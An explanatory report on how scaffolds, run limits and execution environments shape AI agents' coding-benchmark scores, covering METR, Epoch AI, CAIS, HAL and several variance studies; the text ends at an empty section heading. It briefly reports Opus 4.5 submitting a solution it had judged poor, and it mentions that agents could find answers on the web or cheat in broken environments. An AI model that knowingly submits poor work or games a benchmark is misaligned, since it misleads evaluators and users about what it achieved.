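*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) introduced the simple loop on which many later scaffolds build. The model wrote a thought, requested an action, read the result and repeated the process. To answer questions from Wikipedia, it could search for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. Its thoughts had no outside effect but stayed in the context for later steps. The model learned the format from a few examples the researchers wrote by hand. It sometimes got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Evaluators now use the name ReAct for almost any loop in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again.

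METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses a ReAct scaffold and a more elaborate one of its own called Triframe. Before every action in Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals, each through a separate call to a language model. Triframe then executes only the highest-rated proposal. On the duration bug, one actor might propose editing the line at once and another writing a failing test first. Triframe can reject a bad action before it does any damage, but each step takes many more model calls. METR built it for OpenAI's o1-preview and considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

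mini-SWE-agent does much less for the model. Its predecessor, SWE-agent, had a viewer that showed 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checked the code for errors, and a search tool, as Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe. The new version offers only bash, the standard command line. According to the SWE-bench team's *mini-swe-agent* documentation, the agent itself takes about 100 lines of Python. It adds every step to the end of the history, and it runs each command independently, so a model that changes folder in one command starts the next one back where it was. Almost every decision about how to fix the bug is left to the model.

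Claude Code and Codex also have a simple loop at their centre, and METR finds that they differ from its own scaffolds mainly in what surrounds that loop. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds and tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Codex has a tool for updating the plan and comes with different instructions for different OpenAI models. Claude Code can start subagents, which are helper agents that search the code or plan the next steps. It also inserts reminders and details of the environment into the conversation, as Meridian Labs' *Agent Scaffolds* documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised these products for their own models, whereas METR has not optimised its scaffolds for any model family.

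Evaluators can get some of these features without using a developer's product. The UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* documentation describes a general scaffold, modelled on Claude Code and Codex, that adds subagents, memory and planning to a ReAct loop.

### One scaffold for every model, or each model in its own

Testing every model in the same scaffold, as the SWE-bench team's Bash Only leaderboard does, removes scaffold differences from the comparison, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Brand and Denain point out that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Brand and Denain also found that some models often could not call SWE-agent's tools at all. Every such run counted as a failure, so those scores are weak evidence of whether the models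 could fix the bugs.

Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem in its SWE-bench runs by giving models bash, an Anthropic-style editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool. It chose these two styles because they belong to the two leading coding APIs and other developers often adopt them. In February 2026 it added OpenAI's newer built-in tools for models released after GPT-5.1. This probably measures those models more fairly, but the scaffold is no longer quite the same for every model.

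Running a model in its developer's own product tests the whole product, including its prompts and subagents. This is useful to a company thinking of buying Claude Code. If Claude in Claude Code beats GPT in Codex, the company learns which product did better on those tasks, but not whether the model was the reason.

Products are also designed for a user who checks on the work. METR saw GPT-5 in Codex end many runs by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR found neither product clearly better than its own scaffolds. It had also adapted both by adding retries for requests that timed out and messages about the remaining tokens, so it did not test exactly what customers use.

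Scaffolds, like prompts, can be fitted to the test questions. The risk is especially high on SWE-bench Verified, where nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. An engineer who reads the failed runs and adds advice on Django's test system could raise the score noticeably without making the agent better at other code. Brand and Denain warn that scaffolds optimised for the benchmark may not work as well on real coding tasks. Some of these scaffolds also generate several solutions and select one, which costs more. Brand and Denain therefore recommend looking at the score from a single attempt, which is closer to what people get from a tool like Claude Code.

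Epoch AI advises comparing models in a standard scaffold and using leading products to assess the frontier, which is a reasonable response to these problems. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model also risks overfitting to the test. The advice is harder to apply to the question most people ask, how fast the frontier is moving, because a standard scaffold may hold back the newest models and a product changes along with the model inside it. Epoch now publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex as well as from its own scaffold. Running both kinds of scaffold takes extra work, but a gain that appears in both is stronger evidence that the model itself has improved than a gain in only one.

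### Step limits, token budgets and reasoning effort

Stopping rules usually include a limit on steps, tokens or money. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, after finding that more steps did not help. Only about 1% of the correct answers had needed all the allowed steps, so these limits barely reduced accuracy.

Limits on spending and turns lowered scores considerably on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench from the company Scale AI. According to the notes to its code, the runs for the original paper stopped at $2 or 50 turns per task. The best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3%. Scale acknowledged that the limits had held models back and ran them again with 250 turns and no limit on cost. In the first results from these runs, GPT-5 scored 36.3% at high reasoning effort. The paper's figure isn't labeled with a reasoning effort, so the limits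 may not account for all 13 points. Even so, the paper's finding that models solved less than a quarter of the tasks partly reflected Scale's limits, not just what the models could do.

Token limits are harder to judge because the scaffold resends the conversation at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. Over n steps, the model rereads

2,000 × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens of earlier material. After 100 steps that comes to 9.9 million, although the conversation itself is only 200,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Hosts can store, or cache, their work on the repeated part, so Epoch sets one limit of 20 million tokens for cached reading and another of 2 million for everything else, including reasoning. The run in this example would reach the first limit after about 140 steps. Epoch says that models hit its limits only when something has gone wrong,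 such as getting stuck in a loop, and it then grades whatever the agent has done so far.

It also matters whether the limit is set in dollars, turns or tokens. A dollar limit stops an expensive model sooner than a cheap one, while a turn limit favours a model that packs several operations into one command. Higher reasoning effort uses more tokens at each step, so the model reaches a token limit earlier in the task. An evaluator who raises the effort without raising the token limit may see the score fall and wrongly conclude that extra thinking does not help.

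METR shows how to check whether a token budget is too small. It gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million, regardless of scaffold. It then plotted each agent's score against tokens used, counting runs that had not yet finished as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result hardly changed, and METR concluded that the budget was probably not an important factor.

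### Who makes the choice in practice

A benchmark owner can prescribe a scaffold for its own leaderboard but usually not for results published elsewhere. Scale tested the models in its paper "under a unified scaffold", according to the Scale Labs abstract, and that scaffold was SWE-agent. However, Scale's instructions in its code allow other users to generate fixes with their "harness of choice". A developer can therefore run its model in its own product and publish the result as a SWE-Bench Pro score.

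Independent evaluators often choose a minimal scaffold because developers' methods differ. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives this reason for using a scaffold with only a bash tool. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses a command-line scaffold called Terminus-2 for every model. As a check, CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, and the resulting score was closer to OpenAI's published score than the Terminus-2 score was.

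One model can thus have a score from the benchmark's owner, another from the model's developer and several from independent evaluators, all on the same tasks. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, Scale lists 59.1%, OpenAI reports 57.7% and CAIS measured 50.5% with Terminus-2.

### Why scaffolds go out of date

Scaffold designers add features to make up for what current models do badly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers changed their scaffold to clear the context and start afresh. When they ran the same scaffold with Opus 4.5, they found that the assumption behind this change no longer held. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes scaffold design as partly a matter of deciding what to remove as models improve. The SWE-bench team put a lot of effort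 into special tools for SWE-agent in 2024, and a year later it considered many of them unnecessary.

A scaffold can also lack something that newer models were trained to use. Developers increasingly train the models themselves to plan, use tools and recover from errors, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026). A model trained to edit files with one kind of patch tool may do worse in an older scaffold with a different editor.

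Keeping one scaffold for years therefore holds the conditions constant but doesn't guarantee a fair measure of progress. A viewer that shows 100 lines at a time might help an older model and slow down a newer one, which would make the measured gain too small. If developers train new models on the leaderboard's scaffold, the measured gain could be larger than users would see with other scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent has fewer parts that can go out of date, but it keeps the whole history, so it probably works better for tasks that fit in the context window than for very long ones.

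Replacing the scaffold can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, the top five entries are marked as run in mini-SWE-agent. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 51.9%. Opus 4.5, which is unmarked, scores 45.9%, so some of the six-point gain may come from the new scaffold. Scale reported that the two scaffolds gave comparable results, but only for Sonnet 4.5. The leaderboard also still ranks results from the old 50-turn limit with the rest, showing them in grey.

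After its February 2026 upgrade, which also changed the environments and token limits, Epoch retested key models, and their scores improved significantly. Its default graph now shows only results from the new version. This keeps the old and new setups apart, but it requires more runs and leaves out any older model that Epoch has not retested.

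## How much of a score the scaffold accounts for

Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade of its SWE-bench runs changed several things at once, so the higher scores do not show how much the new scaffold contributed. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and hold everything else constant. Few published comparisons fully do this. In those that come close, the score gap between scaffolds ranges from almost nothing to more than thirty points.

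### Comparisons that found large gaps

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. These are the largest gaps, so two scaffolds picked at random would usually differ by less. In an earlier review of the benchmark, Epoch AI judged that the scaffold affects the score as much as the model's abilities do.

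Zhang and colleagues list similar cases. Grok 4 scores 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% with the scaffold of its developer, xAI. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, engineers raised one model's score from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompt, adding software between the model and its tools, and making the agent verify its work. Such a list probably overstates the typical effect, because engineers who rebuild a scaffold and gain nothing rarely publish the result.

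Zhang and colleagues also note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, Scale's standard setup, and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both figures from a leaderboard kept by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. Other results for the same model make it doubtful that the scaffold caused the whole 9.5-point gap. They come from an Augment Code test of three coding products under one evaluation setup, reported by Future AGI, another software vendor, and from a CAIS run of the model in the command-line scaffold Terminus-2.

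| Scaffold | Source of the result | Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Scale | 45.9% |
| Claude Code, Cursor and Auggie | Augment Code | 49.75% to 51.80% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's own setup | Anthropic | 51.6% |
| Claude Code | Morph's leaderboard | 55.4% |

Claude Code scored at most 51.8% in Augment Code's test, at least 3.6 points below the figure on Morph's list. Both results are for the same product, so the difference must come from something else, such as its version, the run limits or chance. Terminus-2 has none of Claude Code's special features and still did about as well as the three products. The SEAL result may therefore be unusually low, in which case most of the gap exists because SEAL lowered the score, not because Claude Code raised it.

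In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) designed an experiment to isolate the effect of the scaffold and published the hypotheses before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

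Starace calculated the gap between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. On the 53 easier questions, the gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5. On the 86 harder questions, it was 20 for Haiku, 17 for Gemini, 14 for Opus, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

The study's headline figure for Opus on the harder questions is higher, at 28 points. Starace got it by excluding runs hit by a software defect, which mostly affected Opus in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures gives the 14 points above. Excluding them is reasonable because a crash in the connecting software isn't evidence about the scaffold's design. But if the defect mainly affected long runs, the remaining questions were probably easier, which would make the elaborate scaffolds look better than they are.

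Chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst scores, because the gap can't be negative and so doesn't average out to zero. If three equally good scaffolds each had an independent chance error of three points, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about five points on average. GPT-5.5's gaps are about that size, but Haiku's are much too large to be explained by chance of this kind.

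Starace also departed from the published plan in ways that limit the result:

- The plan was to let the models reason before answering, but Starace turned reasoning off to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may supply some of the thinking it would normally do unprompted, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.
- ReAct had a web browser that the model steered from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the tools as well as the loop.
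- Of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level, 15 were incomplete. In all, 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

Haiku's results provide the cleanest evidence. On the easier questions, its scores in the plan-first and planner-actor-rater scaffolds were clearly different, even though both scaffolds had the same tools.

### Comparisons that found small gaps

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task (in the working time of a skilled person) that the agent completes half the time. To allow for chance, METR used a bootstrap, resampling its results many times and recalculating the horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR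 had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials of the products with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

These percentages show how often one scaffold did better than the other, not by how much, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. METR also thinks that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might make the products moderately better. The products made some avoidable mistakes. In several runs of a task that limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries on a script that failed to print the results.

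*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. On 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

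Each scaffold also had typical failures, which were the same for both models. Goose runs failed mostly because of faulty reasoning, OpenHands runs because of poor checking or too many turns, and OpenCode runs because of idle loops and timeouts. The scaffolds affected how the agents worked, even though the pass rates were similar.

With 50 tasks, eight points equals four tasks, so a study this size could easily miss a real gap of five points. The difference in token use could also have affected scores if the token budget had been tight.

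Small samples can also make the scaffold's effect look too large. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* used 15 τ-bench tasks and found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, or four tasks. But Claude Sonnet's score rose from 73% to 87% on a rerun in the same scaffold with nothing changed.

The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) reanalysed a larger set of results from the software company Ramp, which had run 13 coding models both in their own scaffolds and in a generic scaffold with only bash. The table shows the three models that did best after the switch to the generic scaffold and the three that lost most. The index, calculated by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, combines scores from many benchmarks.

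| Model | Index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The two models with the highest index in this table lost almost nothing or gained when they moved to the generic scaffold, but the move reversed the order of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. The effect of a scaffold can therefore differ widely between models even when the average effect is small.

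### Splitting the variation into model, scaffold and interaction

To separate these effects, statisticians write the score of model M in scaffold H as a sum:

B(M, H) = μ + a(M) + b(H) + c(M, H)

Here μ is the average of all the scores, a(M) is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and b(H) is the same for the scaffold. The last term, c(M, H), is the interaction, the remaining difference that arises because a model suits some scaffolds better than others. If every model runs in every scaffold, the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from μ) is the sum of the variances of a, b and c.

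Zhang and colleagues cite four scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many models in a few standard scaffolds. Each score is for 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, run in either SWE-agent, a scaffold built for such problems, or HAL Generalist.

| | SWE-agent | HAL Generalist | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46% | 12% | 29% |
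| Scaffold's average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

The models' averages lie 11 points on either side of the overall average of 40, so the model variance is 11² = 121. The scaffolds' averages lie 17 points on either side, so the scaffold variance is 17² = 289. The interaction is zero because adding the model and scaffold effects to the overall average gives every score exactly, as in 40 + 11 + 17 = 68 for Sonnet in SWE-agent.

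The scaffold accounts for about 70% of the variance in scores (289 of 410). Sonnet leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both scaffolds, so changing the scaffold for both models does not affect their ranking. Comparing scores from different scaffolds can reverse the ranking, however, because Sonnet's 34% in HAL Generalist is lower than GPT-5's 46% in SWE-agent.

Sonnet and GPT-5 both dropped by 34 points, but the exact match is partly luck. With only 50 tasks, the difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 13 points, assuming the runs are independent. The drops are also equal only in points, since Sonnet lost half its score and GPT-5 lost almost three quarters.

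The same calculation on Ramp's results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra gives the opposite picture. The model variance is 4.0, the scaffold variance 2.6 and the interaction 10.9. The interaction makes up more than 60% of the total, and the better model depends on the scaffold. (These two models come from opposite ends of Ramp's table, so a typical pair would show less interaction. "Own scaffold" also means a different product for each of them.)

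METR's preliminary finding is that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If further measurements confirm this, it would also be an interaction between model and scaffold. Whether it reversed the ranking would depend on the initial gap between the two models.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang and colleagues claim that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects scores at least as much as the model does. They argue that a model receives only what the scaffold puts in its context and can correct a mistake only if the scaffold reports it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but keeping track of a long task and recovering from errors still depend on the scaffold.

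One study ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the context and did not retry failed tool requests. The improved scaffold compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed requests. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work at each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

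| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Every model did better with each improvement to the scaffold, gaining between 8.5 and 13 points in total. Within any one scaffold, the models were at most five points apart. Zhang and colleagues report an average scaffold variance of 18.5 and an average model variance of 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include the interaction between scaffold and model, because each is calculated from the spread within single rows or columns of the table. Separating the three parts gives 16.7 for the scaffold, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction, so the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance in this experiment.

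Much of that result follows from the design. Zhang and colleagues chose these models because their coding scores on a public leaderboard were almost identical, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, which made a small model variance likely. They also built the scaffolds to range from bare to elaborate. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every scaffold, the model variance would have risen from 0.6 to about 75, while the scaffold variance would have stayed at 16.7.

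Restricting the comparison to similar models makes almost any other factor appear to matter more than the choice of model. The restriction is still reasonable for someone choosing between the top few entries on a leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good test of whether models are comparable, since the leaderboard scores used to judge this also depend on scaffolds.

They also count six reversals, out of nine possible, in which two models changed places between two scaffolds. Three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one extra task solved in one of the two runs. The models were tied at those points in the first run, which leaves only three reversals. The other three reversals involve leads of two to five points on 100 tasks, which a different set of tasks could easily change.

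The gain from better scaffolding is better supported, because it appeared for all three models in both runs. It might have been somewhat smaller if the limit had been higher than 50 steps. In the logs, agents in the minimal scaffold often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke other tests.

Studies with a wider range of models find less of an imbalance between scaffold and model effects. *How good is your harness?*, which separates the two effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0, finds that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) pooled HAL's nine benchmarks and could not tell whether the model variance or the scaffold variance was larger. The evidence supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion when the models are close rivals, but not as a general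 rule.

### Does the ranking survive a change of scaffold?

For a comparison of models in one fixed scaffold, the interaction matters more than the scaffold variance. A scaffold that lowers every score by ten points leaves the order unchanged. Hardy and colleagues therefore define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how far two scaffolds would put the same models in the same order on the same tasks. For a benchmark with very many tasks, it approaches

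model variance / (model variance + interaction variance).

A value of 1 means that the scaffold does not affect the ranking, and a value near 0 means that the ranking under one scaffold barely predicts the ranking under another. Hardy and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentages, but the formula can be applied to the two examples above. The HAL pair gives 121 / (121 + 0) = 1, despite a 34-point effect on the scores. The Ramp pair gives 4.0 / (4.0 + 10.9) ≈ 0.27, although the scaffold's average effect was only about three points.

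Across HAL's benchmarks, the estimates range from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce scientific results from a paper's code. The intervals are wide but do not overlap, so the two benchmarks probably differ.

The estimates are uncertain because HAL has used only two or three scaffolds on each benchmark and has not run every model in all of them. On the SWE-bench tasks, the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed contain 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so only two models ran in both scaffolds. A low estimate can also arise either because the scaffolds favour different models or because the models are so similar that a small interaction between model and scaffold can change their order.

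The same analysis shows that a leaderboard can rank complete agents reliably but models poorly. Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of HAL's rankings ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for model-scaffold pairs, but only from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. Where the interaction between model and scaffold dominates, running the models in more scaffolds would improve the model ranking more than adding tasks would. On Online Mind2Web, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

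Hardy and colleagues also found signs that scaffolds affect which tasks an agent solves, even when the total stays about the same. They estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether evaluators can save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga chose the tasks using agents from all scaffolds but one, then checked whether those tasks ranked the agents in the remaining scaffold in the same order as the full benchmark did. The study appears to support a more reassuring conclusion, that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change, but it compares rankings on some of the tasks with rankings on all of them, within the same scaffold.

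In the hardest tests, the shorter benchmark put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. It was worse at predicting the scores themselves, and the share of variation it explained fell from 90% to 65% when the scaffold was new. But both rankings in each comparison come from the same agents in the same scaffolds. The study does not test whether GPT-5 would still beat Kimi if both moved from one scaffold to another, so its results don't contradict the low reliability on Online Mind2Web.

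### Are stronger models less sensitive to the scaffold?

Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. A plausible reason is that a strong model can keep its own notes, check its own work and try a different command after an error, so it needs less help from the scaffold. CAIS's results for one family of OpenAI models fit the idea.

| Model, at its highest effort | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in points |
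|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The choice of scaffold changes how much better a larger model appears to be than a smaller one. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.4 nano by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than three in Codex. HAL's results also suggest this, since OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points in HAL Generalist while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 lost 34.

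Ramp's data show a similar tendency across developers. When micjm plotted each model's loss in the generic scaffold against its intelligence index, stronger models tended to lose less. The index explains 30% of the variation in the losses. If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty (p = 0.051). This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only 13 models.

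The developer may explain part of that pattern. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Anthropic made the two strongest models in the table, and OpenAI made the two that lost the most. If Anthropic's models perform better with a plain command line, the plot would show a link with intelligence even if intelligence made no difference.

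Starace predicted that the frontier models would show smaller gaps, but the data did not support this. With the defective runs counted as failures, Sonnet was the least sensitive of the three Claude models at both difficulty levels, although Opus is stronger. Without those runs, Opus's gap shrank to 3 points on the easier questions, as predicted, but grew to 28 on the harder ones, compared with 22 for Sonnet.

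Task difficulty could explain why a scaffold adds little to some models' scores. If a model already answers 95% of the easy questions correctly, no scaffold can add more than five points, whether or not the model depends on one. Harder tasks leave more room to improve and usually have more steps where a plan or a check can help. An evaluator who tests all models on the same tasks therefore cannot easily tell whether a scaffold adds little because the model doesn't need it or because the model's score is already near the maximum.

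Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold will still matter as models improve, and point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models got better. This is weak evidence about scores, because a company also changes its product to suit customers. The redesign is compatible with Anthropic's own account of removing outdated features, since a model may no longer need help with a one-hour task but still need it for work that lasts a week.

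### Why the measurements disagree

Differences in scaffold quality explain much of the gap in scores between scaffolds. Most of the largest gaps come from comparing a well-suited scaffold with one that is minimal, badly matched to the task or less developed. For example, HAL Generalist is a general-purpose scaffold that was run on software tasks, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left error recovery out of their minimal scaffold. Gaps between competent, finished scaffolds are much smaller. Augment Code's three products scored within about two points of each other, the open-source scaffolds tested by Vats and Golev scored within eight, and METR could not detect a difference between its own scaffolds and the developers' products.

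This may also resolve an apparent conflict between two GPT-5 results. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, which provides only a bare command line, while METR found no advantage for Codex over its own elaborate Triframe scaffold. GPT-5 may do badly with a bare command line, in which case any scaffold with suitable tools would have produced much of the gain. The two organisations also used different tasks, so confirming this would require running GPT-5 in all three scaffolds on one benchmark.

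The scaffold's effect also varies by model family. The GPT models CAIS tested all scored higher in Codex, but Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2 came within 0.2 points of Anthropic's own figure, and Opus 4.6 beat Anthropic's figure by 3.3 points. Ramp's results with a bash-only scaffold show the same contrast between newer OpenAI and Anthropic models. In Starace's experiment, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct on the harder questions for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Some of these differences probably arise because developers optimise their models for particular scaffolds.

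Task type is the least well understood of these explanations. On the web, an agent depends heavily on how the scaffold presents a page and what it lets the agent click, which may be why rankings were so unstable on Online Mind2Web. A command line gives an agent much the same access to a project's files whichever scaffold it uses. Starace also cites a large study by Gringras that tested six models on safety benchmarks and found that the scaffold had little effect once the answer format was held constant.

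## Running and scoring the tasks: machines, time limits, test errors and graders

The scaffold passes an agent's commands to an execution environment, the computer system the agent works in. Coding benchmarks usually use a container, which shares a machine with other containers. Benchmarks that have the agent operate a desktop use a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Epoch AI considers the environment's effect on scores moderate compared with the scaffold's, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat on many tasks.

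The evaluator also decides whether the environment has internet access. An agent that can search the web may find the dataset or a page that repeats the answers, so the evaluator has to keep a list of banned sites up to date. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench without network access, so it has to leave out the tasks whose tests need a connection. It also deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix.

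### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* has the best measurement of how the machine affects scores. Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on their own cluster, and their scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

The mismatch came from how the cluster enforced limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount it reserves and another for the ceiling at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard uses a different system that tolerates such spikes.

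Anthropic tested one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, ranging from a strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts under the strict limit, 2.1% when the limit was three times the recommended amount, and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict limit (p < 0.01).

Fewer crashes explain only part of that rise. Up to the threefold ceiling, the error rate fell by 3.7 points, but success rates varied by just under two points, which could be chance. Most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution anyway. Above the threefold ceiling, the success rate rose by almost four points while the error rate fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, about two points of the rise would remain unexplained. The extra memory let the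 agent use methods that the tighter limits ruled out, such as installing large libraries.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data libraries, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the maths from scratch, which needs far less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another. Anthropic saw the same trend in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other developers' models, so nobody knows how often the limit changes a ranking.

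The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups are documented and match.

Time limits also make the score depend on the speed of the machine. On FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, the model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. A computer twice as fast could check about twice as many cases before the limit. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when busy, though Anthropic has not measured this. A developer can reserve machines for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

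### Tasks left out of the run

When tasks do not run reliably, the evaluator has to repair them, leave them out or count them as failures. OpenAI left 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems out of its o3 and o4-mini evaluations. Suppose a model solves 334 of the remaining 477. Its score could then be:

- 334 / 477 = 70.0% if the evaluator ignores the missing problems
- 334 / 500 = 66.8% if all 23 count as failures
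- 357 / 500 = 71.4% if the model would have solved all 23

Because of the missing problems, the reported 70% could be up to 3.2 points too high or 1.4 points too low, a range of 4.6 points. The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator scores failed API requests as wrong answers.

The real effect of leaving tasks out is probably much smaller. Epoch excludes 16 problems from its SWE-bench runs, and it found that excluding them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official Bash Only leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models on that leaderboard have solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so these problems are not all unusually hard. OpenAI may have left out different problems, but a problem that fails because of its software dependencies is not necessarily hard to solve.

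Developers have left out different numbers of problems. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the faulty ones and used all 500 for later models. OpenAI used 477 again for GPT-5. A one-point gap between scores from different sets of problems is therefore hard to interpret, even if everything else matches.

### Marking by tests, by pattern and by a second model

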